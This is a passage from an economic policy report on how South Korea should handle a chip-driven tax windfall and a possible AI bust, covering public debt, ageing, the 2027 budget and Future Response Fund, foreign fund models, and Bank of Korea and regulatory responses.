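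In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried to reproduce the result and found three problems. A spreadsheet formula left out five countries. The data also left out some early post-war years in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had both high debt and decent growth. And the paper gave every country the same weight, however many years it had spent above 90%.

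The weighting had a large effect. Britain had 19 years of high debt with average growth of 2.4%, while New Zealand had only one such year in the sample, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. The average for the two is −2.6% if each country counts equally and 1.9% if each year does.

| Debt as a share of GDP | Growth in the 2010 paper | Growth after the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
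| 30% to 60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60% to 90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error, which on its own had lowered their growth figure for high debt by about 0.3 points. They denied leaving out years selectively, saying they did not yet have checked data for those years, and defended their weighting as a way to stop a few countries from dominating the average. They pointed out that, after the corrections, growth was still a point lower when debt was above 90% of GDP. In a 2012 paper with Vincent Reinhart, they had found a similar gap of 1.2 points in 26 long episodes of high debt since 1800.

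The corrections removed the sharp drop in growth at debt of 90% of GDP but left a milder link between high debt and slow growth. That link doesn't show which causes which, since a country's debt ratio also rises when its economy stops growing. Rogoff's 2024 paper says later research confirms the link but causation remains hard to prove.

The dispute matters little for the warning about Korea. Korea's debt is far below 90% of GDP, and the argument for keeping it low before a bust depends on how countries respond to crises, which the Romers studied with different data and methods.

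### A moderate debt in an ageing country

Korea's public debt is moderate mainly because the country is only beginning to pay for its aging population. About a fifth of Koreans were 65 or older in 2024, and the statistics office expects the share to reach 40% by 2050. In September 2025, before the chip boom reached its full strength, the finance ministry projected that debt would reach 156% of GDP in 2065 if policies did not change. At that level, an extra percentage point of interest would cost about 1.6% of GDP a year, more than the same increase would cost the United States now.

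Ageing worsens two terms of the debt equation. It reduces the primary balance, because the state spends more on pensions and health care, and it reduces growth, because fewer people work. Its effect on interest rates is unclear, because saving for retirement lowers rates but spending those savings in retirement raises them.

Rogoff's paper treats promised state pensions as a kind of junior debt, which a government can cut more easily than its bonds, but only with serious political damage. Korea has prepared better than many countries because its national pension scheme owns a very large investment fund and a 2025 reform is raising contributions from 9% to 13% of pay. But the government expects the fund to run out in the 2060s. Im reports that Rogoff called the division of money between the old and the young "the biggest pressure on budgets".

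A lasting cut in the yearly deficit would help Korea more with the costs of ageing than paying off some debt during the boom. Suppose Korea starts with debt of 49% of GDP, pays an interest rate one point above its growth rate, and runs a primary deficit of 3% of GDP for 30 years. Its debt would reach about 170% of GDP. If it first used money from the chip boom to pay off debt worth 10% of GDP, its debt would reach 157%. If it instead kept the primary deficit one point lower throughout, its debt would reach 136%.

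The same repayment would be far more valuable in an AI bust, because the government could immediately borrow the money back. Its value as insurance also depends on when the bust comes. Korea would have moderate debt in 2028, but by the 2040s its debt could be near the level of today's most indebted rich countries, leaving the government much less room to respond to a crash.

Faster growth could give Korea more time. Segye Ilbo (2026) reports that Governor Shin told the National Assembly in October that the long decline in the country's potential growth, the pace it can sustain without causing inflation, had reached "a very important turning point". The Bank plans to publish new estimates before the end of the year. But in September, according to Newsway (2026), Shin said that Korea should prepare for population change while it is enjoying the benefits of investment in AI and chips. The governor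 said that a country can see this change coming, unlike most economic shocks.

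## Should Korea save or spend its chip tax windfall?

Korea should save most of its chip tax windfall, the extra tax it collects because chip profits and incomes have surged. That revenue could disappear within a year or two, much faster than a government can cut spending. In December 2026 the National Assembly agreed to set aside 129.2 trillion won for bad years. But it also let total spending rise by 13%, so the government will barely balance its budget in what should be a record year for tax revenue. Politicians argued mostly about whether to put the money in a fund or use it to reduce debt, but how much permanent spending they add matters more.

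### What the National Assembly decided

The Assembly passed an 825 trillion won budget for 2027 on 2 December, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions (조, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*, 2026). The budget is 13.3% larger than the original budget for 2026 (Korea Pro, *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains*, 2026).

Lawmakers also approved the Future Response Fund, a new account for the windfall. It had grown since the government proposed it in September, mainly because tax revenue in 2026 was beating forecasts too. The final figures come from 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*:

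| | Proposed in September | Passed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | 820.9tn won | 825tn won |
| Size of the fund | 162.3tn | 201.5tn |
| Fund's spending on projects | 45.4tn | 39.0tn |
| Fund's reserve for later years | 104.4tn | 129.2tn |
| Change ministers can make to a main spending item without a vote | 30% | 20% |

President Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party wanted the fund, while the main opposition People Power Party wanted to repay debt instead. The opposition won a legal basis for using the fund's spare money to redeem government bonds, and a 5 trillion won cut in bond issuance. That cut is about 9% of the 56.2 trillion won by which revenue from internal taxes (most national taxes, but not customs duties) was exceeding the 2026 budget. A smaller party, the Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that the two large parties had settled the matter in private.

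Project spending fell by 6.4 trillion won mostly because lawmakers moved 11 programmes, worth 6.9 trillion, to other parts of the budget. Before the fund opened, they also took 4.1 trillion won from its rainy-day reserve to pay for their own net additions. Some of that money will go to childcare and veterans' allowances, which are annual expenses.

### Revenue that must not fall back

정 reports that the government's fiscal plan for 2026 to 2030 is based on tax revenue growing by an average of 13.4% a year. Four years of such growth would multiply revenue by 1.65. Growth of 5% a year would multiply it by only 1.22, leaving revenue in 2030 about a quarter lower than under the plan.

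But most of the growth comes in the first year. The government expects tax revenue of 584.4 trillion won in 2027, 50% more than the 390.2 trillion in the original 2026 budget, according to Financial News' *Lee administration to set record 821 trillion won budget next year* (2026). Corporate tax alone should more than double, to 216.7 trillion won, Kim, Lee and Kim report. If the 13.4% average annual growth is measured from the original 2026 budget, revenue reaches about 645 trillion won in 2030, which requires growth of only 3.4% a year after 2027. The government is therefore assuming that revenue will stay near its peak.

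Part of that bet has already proved right. In September the finance ministry raised its 2026 revenue estimate to 478.6 trillion won, according to 김 (2026) in the Herald Business article *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은*. On the 5% path, revenue in 2030 would be about 474 trillion won, slightly less than the new estimate for 2026.

The forecast of revenue growth looks less reliable for 2029 and 2030. Financial News (2026) reports that the government expects the chip boom to last another one to two years, which is hard to reconcile with growth that late. The National Assembly Budget Office, which checks the government's figures for lawmakers, expects tax revenue to exceed its long-run trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030.

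If revenue followed the government's path until 2028 and then dropped to the 5% path, it would fall short by about 170 trillion won each year in 2029 and 2030. The fund's reserve of 129.2 trillion won would cover roughly nine months of the shortfall. If the government borrowed the rest without cutting spending, its debt in 2030 would be about 1,950 trillion won instead of the planned 1,734 trillion. That would be 55% of the GDP in the plan, or 61% if GDP turned out 10% smaller. The government would need to borrow less if the fund saved more in 2028, or if the government had planned to save some of the missing revenue.

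Many rich countries owe more than that, so this would not by itself be a debt crisis. The harder problem is the yearly gap of almost 5% of GDP, which would last until a government raised taxes or cut spending.

The debt forecast has improved greatly in one year. The previous plan had debt at 58% of GDP in 2029 and heading for almost 60% in 2030, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Debt Hits 49% of GDP*. The new plan has it at 49% in 2030. By a rough calculation, half of this improvement comes from less borrowing and half from a higher GDP forecast, which depends heavily on chip prices. In April 2026, the IMF still listed Korea among the countries with the fastest-rising debt ratios. Budget minister Park Hong-keun replied that this might be overstated, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's debt growth 'strictly managed'* (2026). He has been right so far because of a boom that few people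 had forecast.

### Which spending could a later government cut?

Park told reporters that spending would grow more slowly from 2028, and by only about 5% in 2030, but this would not reverse the jump in 2027. In the previous fiscal plan, spending grew by an average of 5.5% a year, according to The Asia Business Daily. At that rate, it would have been about 768 trillion won in 2027, 57 trillion less than the Assembly approved. Without cuts, that extra spending, about 1.8% of GDP, will continue in every later year.

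Some of the new spending will end on its own, but much of it will not. The table gives examples from the 2027 plans. The figures for AI, shares and community centres come from Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026), the defence figure from The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026), and the education grants figure from the education ministry (교육부, 2026).

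| Spending in 2027 | Trillion won | What happens in a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the power company KEPCO | 0.5 | a single purchase, with nothing left to cut |
| Development of advanced AI | 4.7 | ministers can stop, but half-finished work loses most of its value |
| Community centres outside the capital | 1.5 | building ends, but staff and upkeep still cost money |
| More teachers per child in nurseries | 0.5 | cuts mean dismissing teachers |
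| Electricity discounts | 0.35 | cuts raise bills for poorer households |
| Eleven programmes, including child, birth and marriage benefits | 6.9 | families have planned around most of the money |
| Defence | 72.6 | pay and weapons contracts run for years |
| Local education grants | 78.9 | the government has promised that the total will not fall |

The largest item, in the last row, comes from a reform the government proposed with the budget. Since 1972, local education offices have received a fixed share of internal taxes, now 20.79%. Under the reform, their grants would follow economic growth and the number of school-age children, and the government would cover any drop from the previous year.

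The reform has a good purpose, because Korea has fewer pupils every year and a chip boom is a poor reason to give schools much more money. The government expects to save 32 trillion won in 2027.

In a bust, however, the central government would bear more of the lost revenue, because education offices would no longer help absorb it as they did in the 2023 tax shortfall. Local governments receive another 19.24% of internal taxes, so under the old rules, a 100 trillion won fall in these taxes cost the central government about 60 trillion, and local governments and education offices lost the rest. Under the new rules, the central government would lose about 81 trillion.

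Nobody has published a good estimate of what the fund's projects will cost in later years. When the government submitted its bill, the budget ministry said it could not yet reasonably predict the extra cost of new and expanded projects, according to 이 (2026), in *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다…회계연도 예외 더 길게*. This explanation is weak because the ministry already has a forecast of tax revenue for 2030.

### How the Future Response Fund works

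The fund receives the part of each year's internal taxes that exceeds their ten-year trend. The government estimated this amount at 158.5 trillion won for 2027. The fund can also take unexpected revenue from earlier years and keep what it earns on its investments. It has one general account and four others, for young people, new industries, the regions, and education and talent. Ministries submit spending plans every year, and a council decides how to run the fund.

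A ten-year trend is a sensible way to spot a windfall at first, but it gets worse at this as the boom goes on. Suppose tax revenue was 100 a year for a decade, then jumps to 150 and stays there. Each year, officials fit a straight line through the previous ten years and extend it by one year to find the normal level:

| Year of the boom | Revenue | Normal level from the trend | Paid into the fund |
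|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Second | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Third | 150 | 137 | 13 |
| Fourth | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Fifth | 150 | 160 | 0 |

By the fourth year, the formula's trend has risen to include the whole boom, so all of the revenue goes to the ordinary budget. In the fifth year, revenue at one and a half times its old level even counts as a shortfall. The government may calculate its trend differently, but any trend that includes recent years has this fault to some degree. The Budget Office's forecast of no above-trend revenue in 2029 therefore need not imply a collapse in tax revenue. Revenue could still be high by historical standards while the fund received nothing, just when ministers had become most used to the money.

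The law lets the fund deposit its reserve in banks or buy financial assets such as shares and bonds. The government would need the money in a chip slump. If the fund held Korean shares, more than 40% of them by value might be in Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, whose prices would fall along with tax revenue. Safe foreign bonds would suit the fund better, and would also gain value in won if a slump weakened the currency.

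Ministers can move money out of the fund quickly because transferring its reserves to other parts of the budget doesn't require a supplementary budget, the bill that Korean governments normally need for extra spending during the year. Jo Yong-beom, the vice finance minister, compared the fund to a dam that stores money, since money in the general account has to be spent within the year. 여 (2026), in *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*, reports that Kim Hak-soo, a senior researcher at KDI, wanted the law to set out clearly how the fund saves, invests and withdraws money.

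### Borrowing 100 trillion won to save 100 trillion

On 26 November, 52 economists, including the heads of several academic societies, criticised the government for saving 104.4 trillion won in a year when public debt would grow by 106 trillion. Kim Woo-cheol, president of the Korean Association of Public Finance, said this amounted to taking on 100 trillion won of debt to build a 100 trillion won reservoir. The economists thought the government should first run a surplus and save only from that.

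They also put the cost at about 230 billion won a year. The government had recently paid an average of 4.07% on its bonds, while its own example assumed that the fund would earn 3.85%, a difference of 0.22 percentage points on 104.4 trillion won.

Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's fiscal adviser, replied that the money "does not disappear" and that critics were counting the state's debts but ignoring its assets. Ryu is right about the accounting. Public debt would be 48.3% of GDP at the end of 2027 under the September proposal, and about 45% if the government used the reserve to borrow less, but debt minus the reserve would be the same either way.

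The 230 billion won, less than 0.01% of GDP, is also a small price for having cash ready in a crisis. But Korea may not need that cash much, because investors would probably still lend to a government with moderate debt during an AI bust, perhaps at lower rates than in 2026.

The economists' better argument is that governments will be tempted to spend a reserve. Ministers can draw on part of it by themselves, but a government that has repaid debt must ask the Assembly before it borrows again. Korean governments often pass supplementary budgets, so the difference is smaller than it sounds, but the Assembly's own use of the reserve in December supports the economists' argument. Kim Hak-soo asked the government to show that a separate fund would bring larger benefits than repaying debt, and it has not done so convincingly.

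Neither side's proposal solves a more serious problem, which is that Korea's finances look healthy in 2027 mainly because chip prices are high. The government expected a deficit of 0.1% of GDP that year on its main measure, the managed fiscal balance, which excludes the surplus of social security funds such as the national pension. If internal taxes were only at their trend, revenue would be 158.5 trillion won lower and the deficit would be about 5% of GDP. If a third of the extra revenue proved permanent, the deficit would still be about 3.5%.

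### The case for spending now

Ministers think Korea has a rare chance to raise its long-term growth, and the government wants to lift potential growth to 3% a year. Park called the revenue a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, according to Financial News' *Park Hong-keun* (2026). In July he divided the government's plans into two phases. He described 2026 and 2027 as "a time to mobilize the nation's full capacity" (Financial News, 2026). He expects the investments to produce economic returns from 2028, when spending growth would slow.

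The argument for spending has some force, because Korea is ageing fast and both workers and tax revenue will be scarcer in the 2040s. Countries that build power lines, train engineers and develop their own AI early may also gain customers who are hard to win later. Companies are keeping most of the boom's profits and household spending is weak, so public spending is one of the few quick ways to share the gains.

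Whether a project pays for itself depends on how much it raises GDP. If the government borrows at 4% and collects a quarter of any extra GDP, then 39 trillion won of projects must raise GDP by about 6.2 trillion won a year, or 0.2%, just to cover the interest. A good power line could raise GDP enough to do that. Other projects may be worthwhile for different reasons, such as fairness, but they will not help the government pay the interest.

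The fund's contents give little reason to think anyone applied such a test. An adviser to an Assembly committee found that 40.1% of the proposed project money was for existing programmes that ministries had moved into the fund, and only 42.7% for entirely new ones. The new-industries account, which most closely matches the government's argument, had less than a third of the project money and included the electricity discounts. 김 mentions 5.7 billion won for official residences and 100 billion won in allowances and incentives for staff of public agencies. According to 이 (2026), in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?*, 125 of the 131 spending projects went into the budget as ministries had requested, or were additions or increases; a finance ministry normally turns down far more requests.

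Much of the wider investment also adds to Korea's existing bet on AI. The budget proposal included 21.3 trillion won for three large projects, including new chip-making bases and AI for robots. If AI disappoints, these projects would earn less just as tax revenue fell. A larger sum, 62.8 trillion won, would spread the risk better because it was for a broad group of industries that includes small nuclear reactors, energy and entertainment.

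The IMF reportedly welcomed the fund as a buffer against falling tax revenue but warned against using volatile income for permanent or fixed spending. This is close to Rogoff's position. Under this approach, the government could use the windfall for a one-time project such as a power line, but not to promise an ongoing allowance.

### What Norway, Chile and Ireland did

Norway designed its oil fund so that the state cannot claim to be saving oil money while it borrows to pay for ordinary spending. The state pays all its net income from oil and gas into the fund, and parliament then takes out enough to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. Since 2001 a guideline has limited withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The fund invests only abroad.

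The oil price fell from about 115 dollars a barrel in June 2014 to less than 30 in January 2016, and the Norwegian government's oil income dropped by more than half. In 2016 the government took more out of the fund than it put in, for the first time. Investment returns made up the difference, so the fund's value was about the same at the end of the year as at the start. Tens of thousands of people lost jobs in the oil industry, but the rest of the economy kept growing slowly and the government did not have to cut spending suddenly.

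If Korea applied Norway's 3% rate to its reserve, it could spend about 3.9 trillion won a year, a tenth of what the fund will spend on projects in 2027. The comparison is a little unfair, because Norway is turning oil that will run out into lasting wealth, while Korea can go on making chips. But it shows how little permanent spending a reserve of this size can support.

Chile's rule is closer to what Korea needs, because Chile also depends on a product with a volatile price. Since 2001 its governments have based spending on the revenue they would collect if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy produced its normal output:

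planned spending = revenue at the long-run copper price and normal output − target surplus

Independent experts estimate the long-run price of copper. If the state would earn 12 from copper at that price but earns 30, it saves the extra 18. In a slump it may spend more than it collects, because it bases its spending on the long-run price.

Chile ran a budget surplus of about 8% of GDP in 2007, during a copper boom, despite protests from people who wanted the money at once. The price of copper fell by about two thirds in the second half of 2008. Chile had about $20 billion in its stabilisation fund and withdrew more than $9 billion in 2009, which helped pay for one of the largest stimulus programmes, relative to GDP, of any emerging economy. GDP fell by a little over 1% that year and grew by almost 6% in 2010.

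Chile's later record is less impressive because the rule depended on politicians' willingness to follow it. Governments repeatedly relaxed or missed their targets, spent most of the stabilisation fund during the pandemic, and let public debt rise from about 5% of GDP in the late 2000s to about 40% by the mid-2020s.

Korea would also find such a rule harder to apply. Copper has a fairly meaningful long-run price, but the cost of storing a given amount of data falls almost every year as chips improve. Experts would have to estimate the chipmakers' normal profits, perhaps from their average margins over several cycles, and nobody knows how much AI has changed what is normal. Even a poor estimate by independent experts might be safer than a trend line that rises to match the boom within a few years.

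Ireland's position is the most similar to Korea's. Three groups of companies paid 46% of its corporate tax in 2024, 김 reports. That year Ireland set up two funds. One is meant to help with the costs of ageing and climate change. It receives 0.8% of GDP every year until 2035 and holds a large share of its money in equities, and the government cannot withdraw money from it before 2041. The other is for downturns and holds cash and safe bonds.

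Korea has combined both purposes and a spending programme in one fund. The 129.2 trillion won reserve resembles Ireland's second fund, but Korea has nothing like the first. If ministers use the reserve to keep projects going when revenue dips, little may be left for a real slump. The 104.4 trillion won reserve proposed in September was about 1.2 times the combined tax shortfalls of 2023 and 2024. But corporate tax revenue was far smaller in those years, so the next shortfall could be much larger.

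### The old and the young

Rogoff expects the greatest pressure on budgets to come from dividing money between old and young. His reason is that older people own much of the wealth and housing and have less to fear from AI, while the young need hope. EconoTimes reports that he thinks public spending should recognise older people's contributions while preserving opportunities for the young.

Korean data support him on wealth. In the official household survey for 2025, households headed by someone under 40 had average net assets of roughly 220 million won, while those headed by someone in their fifties or older had more than 500 million. Some of that gap is normal, because people save during their working lives. Housing makes the gap harder to close, since a young family in Seoul has to buy from an older owner at prices that have risen much faster than most wages.

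But many old Koreans are poor. About 38% of people aged 65 and over had incomes below half the median in 2023, one of the highest rates among rich countries. Some own a home but have little cash, and others have neither, partly because the national pension began only in 1988 and many of them paid into it for just a few years. A policy that treated old people as a rich generation would hurt many of them, so wealth is a better test than age for deciding who should pay more.

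The costs of ageing are large and easier to predict than chip prices. The basic pension, a tax-funded payment that goes to about 70% of people over 65, already costs the central government more than 20 trillion won a year. In 2023 people aged 65 and over were about 18% of those covered by national health insurance but accounted for 44% of its treatment costs. Their treatment cost about 3.6 times as much per person as everyone else's. If that ratio held, the expected rise in their share of the population by 2050 would increase the average cost per person by almost 40%, even without new treatments.

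Younger workers will also bear most of the rise in national pension contributions, which reach their full rate only in 2033. A 25-year-old will pay that rate for most of their career, while a 55-year-old will hardly pay it. Several younger lawmakers from both main parties opposed the 2025 pension reform for this reason.

The evidence on AI and jobs is more tentative. Bank of Korea researchers reported in October 2025 that the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 had fallen by 211,000 in three years, and that 208,000 of these losses were in industries where AI can do much of the work. In the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, about 146,000 of them in those industries. The researchers suggested that AI can do the routine tasks firms give to beginners but cannot yet replace the judgement of experienced staff.

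The falling number of young Koreans explains part of the decline, but it can't explain why almost all the losses were in industries exposed to AI. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut jobs even without AI. The study is consistent with Rogoff's claim that AI threatens young people more, but it doesn't show how much of the decline AI caused.

The government has responded by proposing 43.3 trillion won of support for young people in 2027, covering jobs, education, housing, marriage and children. But the youth account in the Future Response Fund, 6.4 trillion won after the Assembly's changes, depends on the chip windfall, while pensions and health care are legal entitlements. If the extra revenue ends in 2029, ministers will find it easier to cancel a scheme for first jobs than to cut a pension that more than seven million older voters receive.

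## What can the Bank of Korea and financial regulators do?

The Bank of Korea can discourage risky borrowing before a bust and cut interest rates after one, and regulators can limit how much people borrow to buy homes and shares. Neither can stop American companies from cancelling orders for memory chips. In 2026 the Bank raised its interest rate three times, mainly to fight inflation, while regulators spent much of the year restricting risky share funds that they had begun allowing only in May.

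### One interest rate for two economies

The Bank has to set one interest rate for chipmakers with record profits and households that are cutting back. IT manufacturing is now so large that it can push up average growth while the rest of the economy grows slowly. A rate that suits the average is too low for the chip industry and too high for most other people. The rate has little effect on chipmakers, because they build factories with their own profits and sell mostly abroad.

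But the Bank's main duty is to keep inflation near 2%. Consumer prices rose 2.8% in the year to October, down from 3.1% in August (Lee, 2026, *BOK raises key rate by quarter point to 3.25%*). The Bank raised its rate from 2.50% to 2.75% in July, its first increase since January 2023, and to 3.00% in August. It held the rate in October, then raised it to 3.25% on 26 November.

The board was unanimous in July and October but split five to two in November. Hwang Geon-il and Lee Soo-hyung wanted to keep the base rate at 3.00%, according to *'기준금리 0.25%p 인상'⋯황건일·이수형 위원 동결 의견* (이, 2026), which reprints the Bank's statement. The majority cited stronger growth, inflation, household debt and house prices around Seoul.

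Four times a year, each of the seven members also marks three dots to show which rates might be appropriate in six months. 홍 (2026), in *한은 점도표, 3.50% 무게⋯6개월 후 3.75% 가능성도*, gives the results:

| Rate in six months | Dots in August | Dots in November |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00% | 5 | 0 |
| 3.25% | 10 | 6 |
| 3.50% | 6 | 8 |
| 3.75% | 0 | 7 |

None of the dots were for a cut, so the board was not planning for an early bust. But its members had become less united since August, when the rate was 3.00% and almost half of the dots were for one more increase. In November the dots were spread fairly evenly between no more increases, one and two.

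Governor Shin Hyun-song mainly argues that acting early leaves less to do later. He expects inflation to return to the target only in 2028. 이 (2026) reports in *신현송 "금리 동결, 7·8월 연속인상 결실…긴축 계속 이어갈 필요* that in October Shin used a Korean proverb about needing a spade for a job that a hoe could have done earlier, and called that month's pause the reward for the rate increases in July and August.

Interest rates are still not very high. In October the public expected inflation of 2.6% over the next year, which puts the real interest rate at about 0.65%. That is low for an economy that the Bank expects to grow by about 4%.

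However, Morningstar's *Bank of Korea Resumes Rate Hikes as AI Boom Fuels Growth* (2026) quotes economists who see less need to raise rates further. Gareth Leather of Capital Economics expects inflation to approach the target early in 2027, because growth is in industries that use a lot of machinery and few workers. The fall in household spending in the third quarter supports his view. Shin's case depends more on what happens when bonuses, dividends and government money reach households in 2027.

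Government spending makes the Bank's job harder. At a parliamentary hearing in October, opposition members complained that the government was expanding its budget while the Bank was tightening, Etoday reports. They had a point, because the more the government adds to demand, the higher the Bank has to set its rate to meet its inflation target. Saving more of the chip tax windfall, as Rogoff advises, would therefore also help people with mortgages.

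### What higher rates can do before a bust

Higher interest rates prepare a country for a bust mostly by discouraging people from taking on debts they could not repay if they lost their jobs. They also leave more room for cuts. In the 2008 crisis, the Bank of Korea lowered its rate from 5.25% to 2% in about four months. A cut of the same size now would take the rate to zero, which is lower than it has ever been.

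Making room for later cuts is, by itself, a poor reason for the Bank of Korea to raise interest rates. If the Bank raises its rate by one percentage point and later cuts it by the same amount, the rate is back where it started and borrowers have paid more interest in the meantime. The increase helps only if it prevents bad loans or inflation that would make the Bank reluctant to cut.

Higher interest rates mainly hurt people outside the chip industry. Restaurant owners with variable-rate loans pay more interest, for example, while a chipmaker with large deposits earns more. Korea Pro's *Bank of Korea raises rates as chip boom drives sharp upgrade* (2026) warns that borrowing costs could weigh on businesses outside IT.

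The Bank offers some relief through a lending support programme, which lends to banks at low rates to fund selected loans, mostly to small firms. It raised the programme's rate from 1.25% to 1.5% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Korea raises policy rate to 3.25% on growth, inflation* (2026), but that is still 1.75 points below the main rate. Shin thinks the government should provide most of the help for struggling borrowers because interest rates affect everyone and cannot be targeted at the people who need help, according to 홍's *신현송 "선제 대응으로 긴축 부담 줄여야"⋯4%대 성장 자신감* (2026).

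### Will AI end inflation?

Rogoff disagrees with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who thinks AI will produce so much that central banks won't have to worry about inflation. According to Herald Business, Rogoff called Musk a genius who had, to put it generously, never properly learned macroeconomics. He said land would not become abundant and AI would make minerals more expensive. "There are many resources which AI will devour", he said in Im's report.

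They are partly talking about different things. Rogoff's examples concern relative prices, meaning the price of one thing compared with others, while inflation is a rise in prices on average. If rent and energy become 10% more expensive and everything else becomes 2.5% cheaper, a family that spends 20% of its budget on rent and energy has the same total costs as before. A family that spends half its budget on them pays almost 4% more, though average inflation may be zero.

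Average inflation depends on how fast spending grows compared with output:

inflation ≈ growth in total spending − growth in output

If spending grows 6% a year and output grows 4%, prices rise about 2%. If AI doubled output growth to 8% and spending still grew 6%, prices would fall about 2% a year, as Musk expects. But a central bank with a 2% inflation target would cut interest rates to make spending grow faster. Abundance makes low inflation easier to achieve, but a central bank is still needed to keep inflation on target.

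Rogoff's argument about timing is stronger. Companies buy land, copper, chips and electricity for a data centre now, while the extra output comes years later, if at all. AI can therefore raise inflation first and lower it afterwards.

Memory is the clearest example of AI raising a price, since standard DRAM cost 2.6 times as much in November 2026 as a year earlier. There is also good evidence for US electricity. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and serves the data-centre cluster in northern Virginia, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available. The auction price rose from about 29 dollars per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to 333 dollars for 2027–28, even with a price cap.

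The evidence for metals is weaker. Copper prices rose by more than 40% in 2025, but mine accidents and American stockpiling before possible tariffs explain much of the increase. Data centres use only a small share of the world's copper.

AI explains only part of Korea's inflation. In June 2026 prices were 3.2% higher than a year earlier, and oil products alone contributed 0.93 percentage points of that after renewed conflict in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea raises policy rate by 25 bps to 2.75 pct* (2026). By October inflation had spread further. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 2.8%, which the Bank attributed to services and durable goods. Higher memory chip prices may have made phones and computers more expensive, but they can't explain the rise in service prices.

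A bust would probably lower memory chip prices quickly and give the Bank of Korea more freedom to cut rates. House prices would depend more on jobs and credit because, unlike the supply of chips, the supply of land in Seoul can't be expanded.

### Limits on mortgages

Lending limits suit Korea's divided economy better than interest rates do, because they can restrain home buyers without making loans more expensive for restaurants. Korean banks generally may not lend to someone whose yearly payments on all loans would exceed 40% of income. They must calculate those payments at a higher interest rate than the borrower will pay, and in October 2025 regulators raised the difference to three percentage points for mortgages in and around Seoul.

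The margin greatly reduces how much people can borrow. Someone who earns 60 million won a year can spend 2 million a month on loan payments. Over 30 years at 4% interest, that covers a loan of about 419 million won. If the bank has to assume 7%, the limit drops to about 301 million.

The government also capped mortgages in the Seoul area at 600 million won in June 2025, and in October it lowered the cap to 200 million won for the most expensive homes. But prices in major areas of Seoul were still rising a month later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Base Rate Held at 2.50%*. In late 2026, prices were falling in some expensive districts but climbing quickly in Seoul's mid-priced areas, and household lending was growing faster again. The limits may have moved demand towards cheaper homes, but lending might have grown even faster without them.

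### Leveraged funds and margin loans

Regulators made the 2026 share crash worse by allowing leveraged funds tied to Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. Sixteen of them started trading on 27 May, less than a month before the market's peak. Regulators reviewed the funds in 29 days, compared with an average of 62 for exchange-traded funds (Jun 2026, *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*). President Lee Jae-myung said the aim was to bring home money that Koreans were investing in similar funds abroad, and so reduce demand for dollars. By 14 August, small investors at ten brokers had sold these funds at losses totalling 2.32 trillion won.

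The Bank of Korea warned in early July that single-stock leveraged ETFs could make share prices swing more (Lee, 2026, *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*). On 16 July regulators stopped new launches, banned advertising and raised the cash deposit required of investors from 10 million won to 30 million (金融界, 2026, *韩国监管出台单一个股杠杆ETF管控新规*). Brokers also agreed to spread the funds' automatic trades over the day instead of bunching them before the close.

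After the crash of 28 July, the government promised to cap these leveraged funds as a share of each investor's portfolio and to seek emergency powers over the market. The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026) reports that the government cited Hong Kong's flexible rules on leverage as a model. Similar rules could help a lot, because cutting a fund's leverage from 2 to 1.5 times would reduce its forced selling after a fall by more than 60%.

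The market still had one-day falls of more than 5% in October, November and December, so the July rules did not end the swings. The rules may have made the swings smaller, but their effect is hard to separate from that of news about AI and American interest rates.

Rules for margin loans, which investors take from brokers to buy shares, changed less. In September, brokers drew up their own plan to control these loans, and on 30 November they promised to follow it. Voluntary limits are weak protection because a broker that lends less loses customers to one that lends more.

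### Trading halts and a fund to buy shares

Circuit breakers give investors time to check the news and find cash, but they don't change what companies are worth. The KOSPI closed down 10.84% on 28 July even though trading had stopped after it fell 8%, and another halt followed the next day. Halts can also speed up a fall if investors rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it closed the market early twice.

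In late November the government turned to direct support. It let companies buy back more of their own shares each day for three months and stepped up its search for illegal short selling, according to Segye Ilbo. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Some people in the securities industry wanted a complete ban on short selling. *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) studied 30 countries during the 2008 crisis and found that bans made shares harder to trade and mostly failed to support prices.

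The government also prepared a stabilisation fund of 10.76 trillion won, which financial companies had pledged in March 2020 for emergency share purchases. According to *금융당국, 증안펀드 증액 결정⋯10.7조 출자기관 자금 납입 시작* (윤, 2026), the companies began paying in the money on 30 November and agreed to enlarge the fund. Shares rose strongly that day, but they had already been rising since 26 November.

The fund is worth only about 0.3% of the Korean stock market, or roughly two days of foreign selling at the pace of 28 July. It might calm a panic, but it cannot hold up prices if investors expect chip profits to collapse. Regulators are also considering looser safety rules for the financial companies that pay into it, which is risky because in an AI bust those companies would own more falling shares just as their borrowers got into trouble.

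### Dollars for an emergency

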